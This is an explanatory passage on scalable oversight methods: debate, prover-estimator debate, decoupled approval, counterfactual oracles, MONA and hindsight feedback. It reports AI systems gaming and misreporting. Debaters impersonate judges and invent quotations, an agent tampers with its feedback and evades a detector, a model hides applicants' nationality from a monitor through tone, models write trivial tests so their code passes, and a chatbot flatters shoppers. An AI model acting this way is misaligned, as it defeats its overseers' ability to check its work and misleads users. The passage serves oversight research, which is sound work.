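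Irving and colleagues proved a general version by replacing the judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only questions that it can solve quickly. If one adviser may supply a statement x, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. In a debate, Alice chooses x to make H accept, and Bob then chooses y to make H reject. Alice can win on question q if

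there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may also grow polynomially, perfectly played debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. The proof assumes perfect play and debaters with unlimited computing power, so its authors call it only an analogy for debates between real AI systems.

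"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that recognized a digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, three per player. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images. When the liar didn't have to name its digit in advance, this fell to 74.4%. Successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s, probably because players could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest player couldn't show the blank space where an 8 would have had a line.

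With people and language models, more can go wrong. The debaters must be about equally strong, or one could tell lies that the other can't refute, and neither can be allowed to fake the evidence it shows. Training must bring the debaters close to the best possible play and keep them there, but two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies and let a liar win for a while. The judge must be able to decide the small claim on which the debate ends. Irving and colleagues worried that people judge arguments by what they already believe. For example, Bob's rebuttal may depend on a premise that both AIs accept but the judge doesn't.

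### When the two pressures cancel

Both debaters adapt to the judge, so debate leaves the judge inside the loop and sets one AI's pressure against the other's. Let qA and qB be the real strength of each side's case, and let eA and eB be the amounts by which the judge overrates them. Alice wins if

qA − qB > eB − eA.

In a debate, the judge can be badly wrong about how strong each case is and still pick the stronger one, as long as the mistakes don't favour one side. An error that helps both sides equally doesn't change which case looks stronger, whereas an AI proposing a plan alone gets the full benefit of any error in its favour.

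Suppose the hospital manager trusts confident cost figures, even without a source. Alice defends the short plan, Bob wants to wait until staff have copied the allergy notes, and each may make one more statement. A confident figure moves the manager two points toward whoever gives it. The notes take some explaining and move the manager only one point toward Bob. If Alice gives a figure and Bob raises the notes, Alice leads by a point. If Bob gives a figure too, they are level, so training teaches him to give a figure instead of raising the notes. The manager's two errors then cancel, but the manager has no basis for choosing between the plans and never hears about the notes.

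Bob could instead attack Alice's figure. If the manager ignores the figure because it has no source and takes off another point for bluffing, Bob's attack is worth three points, and Alice learns to stop inventing figures. If the manager finds arguments about sources tedious and takes off only half a point, Bob does better by offering a figure of its own. These pressures therefore push the debaters toward the truth only if exposing a weak claim sways the judge more than making one.

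The errors also don't cancel when only one side can use the weakness. Alice can calculate the cost of a longer shutdown to the nearest pound, but Bob can't put such an exact figure on a missed allergy.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a debater's style affects the verdict. Each of 369 people read one debate between two AIs about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a known bias, such as extra length, jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, though none was statistically significant on its own.

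The researchers kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. They also never had both sides use a style at once, so they didn't test whether the effects cancel. Speaking order mattered more than style. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but most people didn't identify it.

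### What judges gain from hearing both sides

Debate has worked best when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about a passage that only the debaters could see and quote. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Khan and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. If a consultant presents no contrary evidence, the judge can't tell whether there is none or the consultant is hiding it. In the debates, most wrong verdicts occurred because the debater with the correct answer argued poorly, often by choosing the wrong quotations.

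The results are weaker when the judge has the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone on mathematics, programming, logic and questions with images. The paper also examines 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. In six of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater took advantage of it.

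*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found a condition that may explain the mixed results. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. In three of five pairings of models, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

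A judge may also learn more when the AIs cooperate than when they compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. This improved results by 6.3% for the weakest judge but made them slightly worse for two stronger ones.

Debate faces a harder test when people already have beliefs about the topic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on unfamiliar technologies with 507 people, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often the judges were right before and after a debate.

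| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not statistically significant, but the other changes were. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The researchers also instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. After a debate, copies with a true belief were right slightly more often, while accuracy among copies with a false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Debate seems to have strengthened whatever belief each copy started with, much as Irving and colleagues feared it would for people.

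### Training the debaters to win

Most of these debaters had no chance to learn their judge's weaknesses, but trained debaters do. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several earlier attempts to train them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used self-play, in which a model debated reading-comprehension questions against itself. It had to defend the wrong answer half the time, and the training made judges more accurate. Gould and colleagues (2026) imitated training by choosing the best of several statements. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimizing the critic added little. When Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics, the solutions improved, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

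Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both Alice, who solves a mathematics problem, and Bob, who attacks the solution. A smaller model, which did not change during training, judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was the share of these judgements that favoured Alice, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

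Without an opponent, Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or the critic. With Bob as an opponent, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and Alice didn't develop the same tricks. For comparison, training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

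This success depended on a rule that limited Bob's attacks to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Alice's attempts to sway the judge did not offset Bob's. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably learn to exploit the judge during debate training unless developers restrict them. However, the limit may leave Bob too few words to explain a subtle error.

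When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its step-by-step reasoning, both sides exploited this. Bob invented quotations and wrote in capital letters. When Alice was allowed to reply, she used capitals and accusations too. Even so, the judge was more accurate with Alice's reply than without it, so some useful information got through. Similarly, the hospital manager might still learn about the allergy notes even if the two AIs mostly argued over cost figures.

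In another test, two of Alice's solutions competed without any criticism, and the judge chose between them. Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Both solutions could use whatever the judge liked, and neither exposed a flaw in the other.

Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when the researchers rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. These results come from mathematics problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound reasoning from persuasion on subjective questions, which include much of what a hospital manager has to decide.

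### Flaws that neither side can find

For debate to work, Bob has to find the flaw in Alice's argument, not just know that there is one. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

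A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. Alice can still claim that the number is prime by splitting the smaller numbers into ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but not which one. Whichever range he picks, Alice splits it again.

Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe for arguing dishonestly. The debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the desired answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, and repeats the step many times. The result is either a defence of something true or a collection of false premises that nobody has refuted. An honest expert's argument can look much the same to the judge, because it too may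 have many steps that all need to be right. Barnes and Christiano conclude that such debates can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search, or when it would take many errors to overturn it.

The hospital could face the same problem. Suppose the old database has 1,000 fields, and Alice claims that the transfer preserves all of them. Bob can tell from the new database's size that a field is missing, but not which one. Alice splits the fields into ten groups, and Bob picks one to examine. Alice splits that group into ten smaller ones, Bob picks again, and Alice splits Bob's choice into single fields. If Bob picks at random each time, including the final field, it finds the missing one in one debate out of 1,000 on average.

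Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the roles so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Each round has three main steps:

1. Alice, the prover, divides the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the sub-claims are true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim for the next round and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

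A human judges the last claim. Alice earns points when Bob's estimates turn out to be wrong in the direction Alice stated. It also earns points at the start for an answer that agrees with Bob's overall estimate. In the hospital example, Bob gives each of the ten groups a 10% chance of containing the missing field. By the third round, Bob's estimate for any single field is 0.1%. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so it will almost certainly pick a sound field. Bob's estimate for that field is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so Alice gains almost nothing and the false claim fails.

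The protocol must also let a truthful Alice win even if Bob unfairly doubts everything, which requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds do. The conclusion changes only if a sixth of all the studies are wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true has a ρ of 10, and has no advantage over checking every part. Alice would need a more stable argument for the hospital plan, such as one based on several independent comparisons of the old and new records.

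Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against false arguments, whether or not they are stable. The protocol therefore rejects some true but unstable arguments instead of accepting false ones. The computation Bob needs can grow exponentially with the number of sub-claims per round, and with ten sub-claims the bound includes a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the original definition of stability.

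*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method. Alice states which sub-claims are true, and Bob either challenges one of them or wins by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on them. Suppose they are debating whether most studies support a drug. If most don't, but Alice says two thirds do, checking a random study from those she counts as supportive will expose a false claim at least a quarter of the time. If she says 50 of 99 do, Bob can object that a single error would reverse the result. Honesty is the best strategy on every question under this method, whatever the other side does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average.

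With d rounds, Bob may need roughly ρᵈ debates to catch a lie. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses the human judge only to answer questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still lists obfuscated arguments as an open problem and wants a collection of questions where a dishonest AI could use such arguments.

### Questions the judge gets wrong

All these proofs assume that the judge answers the final small question correctly. Irving isolates this assumption by imagining a judge with time to follow every branch of the argument. If people are systematically biased, even that exhaustive review could reach a bad conclusion, and debate is only a faster way of doing the same review. His example is people's optimism about whether new AI safety schemes will work, which matters because many organizations plan to use AI for safety research.

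*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which Irving wrote for AISI in 2025, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Irving proposes letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers on up to that share of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that survives any set of errors within that limit. This can also hurt an honest Alice because, as a reader pointed out, the few answers Bob may overwrite could include every one that a particular argument needs.

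The larger difficulty is choosing which questions ε is a share of. Suppose the hospital's managers misjudge 1% of ordinary questions about its computer systems, namely those about free-text notes. Debaters that train to win may steer half of their debates toward those notes, and the managers then get half of the final questions wrong. If ε is a share of ordinary questions, Bob is allowed to overwrite every answer about the notes, but somebody has to define what an ordinary question is. If ε is a share of the questions that debates end on, Bob is allowed to overwrite only 1% of them, which is far too few when half are wrong.

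*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that optimization will likewise leave AI-written safety research with mainly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that shared weights and training data may make different AIs' mistakes more alike.

More judges help if they don't all make the same mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, groups of people whose votes were weighted by confidence went from 45.8% correct before a debate to 65.3% after it. Expanding panels of AI judges from three to seven brought no significant improvement. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, reports that the best three-judge jury was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate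 than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Discussion can also make a panel worse. In panels of three copies of one AI model, judges who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. Forcing the copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49% to 44%. A hospital that added a pharmacist to a panel of IT managers would do well to collect everyone's vote before they talked.

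## Training methods that remove the incentive to influence the reviewer

In a debate, each AI still gains by swaying the judge, and developers rely on its opponent to expose the attempt. Developers can instead change the training rule so that an AI gets no reward for certain kinds of influence. Researchers have proposed several such rules, each of which covers some kinds of influence but not others.

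### Judging an action the AI did not take

Suppose the hospital's AI is carrying out the migration, and the IT manager rates its actions while watching a screen of error alerts, which the AI can switch off. A quiet screen makes the manager think all is well, so for the next hour they rate every action 5 points higher. Without this distortion, they would give 2 points for copying another department's records and 0 for switching off the alerts. But the screen is already quiet when they rate the AI for switching off the alerts, so they give that action 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would therefore teach the AI to switch off the alerts.

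Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed asking the reviewer about a different action from the one the AI takes. Each round of training has four steps:

1. In the current state s, the AI draws an action a from its policy π. It separately draws a second action k, called the query, from the same policy.
2. It carries out a, which leads to a new state s′.
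3. The reviewer rates k.
4. Training makes k more or less likely according to the rating.

The method builds on Christiano's approval-directed agents. The reviewer is supposed to consider an action's long-term consequences when rating it, so the AI only has to maximize the rating of one action at a time.

Let δ(s, k) be the rating the reviewer would give without any distortion, and let c(s′) be the distortion that the AI's action caused. Policy-gradient training changes the weights in the direction of the average of

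[δ(s, k) + c(s′)] ∇log π(k | s).

The distortion depends on a, but the AI drew k independently of a. The distortion therefore contributes the average of c(s′) multiplied by the average of ∇log π(k | s). That second average is always zero, because

Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible queries. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so no change in the weights can make all of them more likely at once. What remains is the average change that undistorted ratings would have produced.

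Suppose the hospital's AI starts by choosing each of the two actions half the time. Copying records gets 2 points when the alerts are on and 7 when they are off, for an average of 4.5. Switching off the alerts gets 0 or 5, for an average of 2.5. Both averages are too high, but copying records still scores 2 points more, so the AI learns to do that. The manager could get a similar result by rating every action before the AI carries it out, but then the AI would have to wait for each rating.

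Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks in that world stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its score by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored score ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from apples |
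|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Agents trained with decoupled approval disturbed the blocks as often as an agent with nothing to gain from them, shown in the last row. Most of the improvement had already come from rewarding approval one step at a time. An agent trained that way threw the blocks around if it came across them while collecting apples, but it had no reason to look for them. A version of decoupled approval based on another learning algorithm, Q-learning, reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. These are averages of only two training runs per method.

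The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. OpenAI's coding model learned to evade the monitor of its reasoning in much the same way. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on anyone recognizing the tampering, and the simulated reviewer in this experiment didn't try to penalize it.

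### When the distortion depends on the question

The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to the rating of every query. A persuasive proposal breaks this assumption. When the manager reads the two-line summary of the database transfer, the summary itself causes them to overrate the plan. The distortion is then a function c(k) of the query, and training maximizes

δ(s, k) + c(k),

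whatever action the AI took in the meantime. Decoupling does nothing about the third draft of the hospital's plan.

An action can also raise later ratings of similar actions. For example, the manager may come to prefer short plans after several of them succeed. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and accept that many real settings will contain them. They suspect that decoupled approval can still work if the AI rarely takes such actions. Suppose an action adds 5 points to its own ratings, and the AI takes it 1% of the time. Its rating is then inflated in only 1% of the queries about it, so the average gain is 0.05 points instead of 5. But the gain grows if the AI takes the action more often. This protection doesn't extend to persuasive wording, because the reviewer reads it every time the query contains it.

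The method also needs accurate reviewers, and it makes their work harder. They have to rate actions the AI may never have taken, so they must imagine the results instead of looking at them.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, who devised the siren worlds, went further and removed the reader from the occasions that count. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They assume the worst about its abilities, including that some answer exists which would persuade people to give it more power. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

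1. Somebody asks the oracle to predict a measurable quantity F, and it gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system waits until F is known and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

If I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer's accuracy, the reward is

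R = I × S(F, o).

A suitable score is −(F − o)², where o is the oracle's answer. This score is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. The oracle has to answer before it knows whether an erasure will occur, and it is scored only if one does, so its best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. Nobody reads an erased answer, so it cannot change F, and an answer designed to manipulate readers would not score higher.

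Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company's profit was a fixed number if nobody saw the prediction, and 70% of that number plus 60% of the prediction if investors saw it. So a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network learned to predict the unpublished profits almost perfectly, but its published predictions stayed wrong. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for that company, which would have come true because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

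A prediction that would be right only if nobody read it can be very useful as a warning. The hospital could ask how many allergy records the migration will lose. If the oracle answers 300, the manager investigates, finds the free-text notes and has staff copy them, so the hospital loses none. The forecast turns out to be wrong, but the oracle is not penalized. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks, where people want to use a prediction to prevent the outcome it describes. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning, so the real hospital would not have to withhold answers.

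The original design has practical problems. When an answer is erased, the hospital would have to run the migration without the warning, and an automatic system would have to count the lost allergies. If that system counted only coded allergies, the oracle would learn to answer zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first could foresee this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people read the second one's forecast. The oracle also learns slowly, because it gets feedback only from erasures. If 1% of answers are erased, it takes 50,000 questions to give the oracle feedback 500 times.

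A counterfactual oracle also can't be rewarded in this way for a migration plan, since nobody carries out a plan that nobody has read. For choices between options, the same paper proposes an oracle that may only pick from a short list of answers already known to be safe. People always read its answer, so its pick can still be self-fulfilling, as when a stock tip drives up the share price. The oracle must also maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous in combination.

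### Rewarding each step by a forecast

That last condition is central to a method for AI systems that carry out long tasks. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, which it defines as a strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high reward. For example, the hospital's AI might first write the checks that staff will run on the copied records, and later perform the transfer. If the checks are correct but cover only coded fields, a transfer that drops the free-text notes will pass all of them.

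Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it rewards an early step for what happens later. If rᵢ is the reward at step i, the AI learns to choose the action at that step that maximizes the average of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the task. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it replaces this sum with

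rᵢ + Aᵢ.

The approval Aᵢ is the reviewer's forecast of how much the step will help with the rest of the task. The AI still learns to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that make sense to the reviewer.

Suppose the manager gives thorough checks a total of 0.8 and narrow ones 0.7, and the transfer will later earn 0.6 if the checks are thorough and 1 if they are narrow. Ordinary training with no discounting adds the later reward, so it favours the narrow checks by 1.7 to 1.4. MONA leaves the later reward out and favours the thorough checks by 0.8 to 0.7. The manager doesn't have to know what the AI could do with narrow checks, as long as they think thorough ones are at least slightly better.

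Farquhar and colleagues state the difference between ordinary training and MONA as a theorem about what an AI has an incentive to control. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. An AI has a control incentive over a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to a reward that counts in its training. Under ordinary training, the action at step i affects every later state, and every later state affects a reward that counts, so the AI has an incentive to control all states and rewards from step i to the end. Under MONA, only the reward and approval at step i count, so the AI has an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval at that step.

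Under the theorem, the approval is one of the things an AI has an incentive to control. An AI trained with MONA still gains by making the reviewer think a step is useful, but it no longer gains by using one step to weaken the reviewer's judgment of the next.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected what the model learned about the first.

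In the test-writing task, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote the solution. Another copy of the model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The solution earned a reward for passing the model's own tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model had begun to write the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list already in order, and the solution returned its input unchanged. This model earned high rewards but did badly on the researchers' separate evaluation tests. The MONA model earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. The researchers ran each method ten times.

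The loan task tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model summarized a loan application, and a monitor penalized any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's income and expenses pointed to that decision only 70% of the time. The model received 1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

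Ordinary training produced a model that scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to pass on the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the finances neutrally for the Welsh applicant and with doubt for the English one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 with or without the swap.

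In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model got a higher reward for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone instead of stating it. The researchers think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. If so, a model can learn to hide information from a reviewer even when nobody penalizes it for being open.

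In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid should push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent earns a point for every box, so it does better by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. At one step, which is MONA, it did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the number of steps grew. The approval came from a policy that pushed in only one box, and the researchers added random errors to it. With larger errors, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but the researchers still found a setting at which it did well without blocking the camera.

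MONA can keep an agent from learning to block the camera, and in a further experiment it also corrected an agent that had already learned to do this. The researchers started with a policy that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA replaced this with the intended behaviour.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

A developer might try to improve the reviewer's forecasts by checking what would happen. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a separate copy of the model, which did not change during training, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary. The reward hacking came back, and the model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the other copy to decide by nationality.

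MONA requires that approval depend on whether a step seems good to the reviewer, not on its results. The paper describes a range of possible reviewers. The most cautious reviewer approves a step only if it would help them finish the task themselves. The reviewer used in the main experiments estimates how useful the step will be if the AI continues, without seeing how it continues. This allows more plans, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have written.

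A reviewer could also consult better forecasters, such as a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. But traders in the loan task might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet on a high reward. The reviewer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. A similar problem arises if the reviewer completes the task in a simulator, because the AI's step might lead them to complete a reward hack. In the most extreme case, the reviewer watches the real outcome and passes on the reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

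### What MONA leaves out

MONA doesn't stop a model from writing a single step to impress. In the test-writing task, a model could cheat in the second step alone by writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, and MONA would reward this. It also doesn't prevent flattery within one answer. People who train chatbots by rating single answers already reward one step at a time, and their models still learned to flatter users.

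MONA's benefit therefore depends on the size of each step. If the hospital treats the whole migration plan as one step, the manager approves the two-line summary just as before. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to make each step no larger than the reviewer can judge accurately. The hospital could have the AI propose one department or one kind of record at a time. A step about drug allergies would at least make the manager think about where doctors record them. More capable systems may need very short steps because they can do more damage in each one, but nobody knows how short those steps would have to be.

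With MONA, the AI also misses good plans that the reviewer can't follow. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A reviewer would have forecast poor results from it. But the loss is smaller than with an AI that only imitates people. The paper proves that if the approval equals the results an expert could expect to get after each step, an AI that optimizes it perfectly will do at least as well as the expert.

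The theorem about incentives does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may still pursue a reward hack because of something it learned in other training, or may find one by chance whose first step looks good. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they expected developers to notice and correct those systems' reward hacking. They would consider using it earlier where even rare disguised failures are unacceptable and developers don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

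A broader DeepMind report, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that most methods for limiting an AI's optimization had not been tried on frontier systems, and presents this kind of training as a notable exception. It also warns that a very powerful agent could still exploit the approval. The tests on frontier systems covered only two tasks of two steps each, so they are weak evidence about an AI that works for days.

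### Replacing the ideal reviewer

In the grid task, the approval came from a policy that the researchers had computed from the correct reward, which no real reviewer has. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined what happens when the reviewer has to learn from examples.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using the MONA team's released data. Under ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With ideal approval, these rates were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then trained two simple models, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict reward hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes.

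The 0% result is weak evidence that a learned reviewer is safe, because an agent that mostly fails at the task has few chances to cheat at it. Heath's runs lasted 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring back the reward hacking.

Another difficulty with this kind of reviewer is that someone has to be able to recognize reward hacking, because Heath's second model learned from examples of it. MONA's main attraction is that it should work even when nobody can recognize reward hacking. A hospital could train a model on past migrations that staff had marked as safe or unsafe, but if the staff didn't know about the free-text notes, the model would predict success for a plan that loses them.

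### Foresight or hindsight

MONA relies on reviewers' predictions, which are easy to influence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *RLHS* that reviewers should rate advice in hindsight instead. When people rate advice right after receiving it, they are rating what they expect to happen, and the advice itself shapes that expectation. Training on such ratings rewards an AI for making people too optimistic. In the proposed method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a separate model simulates what the person would do with the advice and what would follow, and the reviewer sees this before giving a rating.

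Their main experiment simulated a shop. A chatbot knew the features of three products, and a customer, played by another language model, had to ask about them. The researchers scored the outcome as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked something the customer required. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

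With immediate ratings, the chatbot learned to promise too much. In one example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, although none were. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none were. On a scale from −1 to 1, immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a real score of −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and the real score was 0.18. The simulator didn't have to be very good, since the real score was still 0.12 when the researchers replaced it with the small model they were training.

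They then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots, and told buyers afterwards whether the product met their requirements.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
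| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the two chatbots apart by how satisfied they felt at first. The same failure let OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update pass its test on users, and a reviewer's forecast under MONA could fail in the same way.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as the simulation gets longer. If a reviewer sees N steps of the outcome, the steps they don't see can change the comparison between two answers by at most

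γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible results of one step. With γ = 0.9 and a difference of 1 between the best and worst results, the limit is 9 for a reviewer who sees no later steps and about 0.13 for one who sees forty. The discount does much of the work here, because it treats distant harm as small. The proof also assumes that the reviewer judges correctly whatever they see.

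Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight addresses flattery, which takes a single step, but encourages reward hacking over several steps. They cite the loan task, where the hacking returned once approval depended on a simulated decision.

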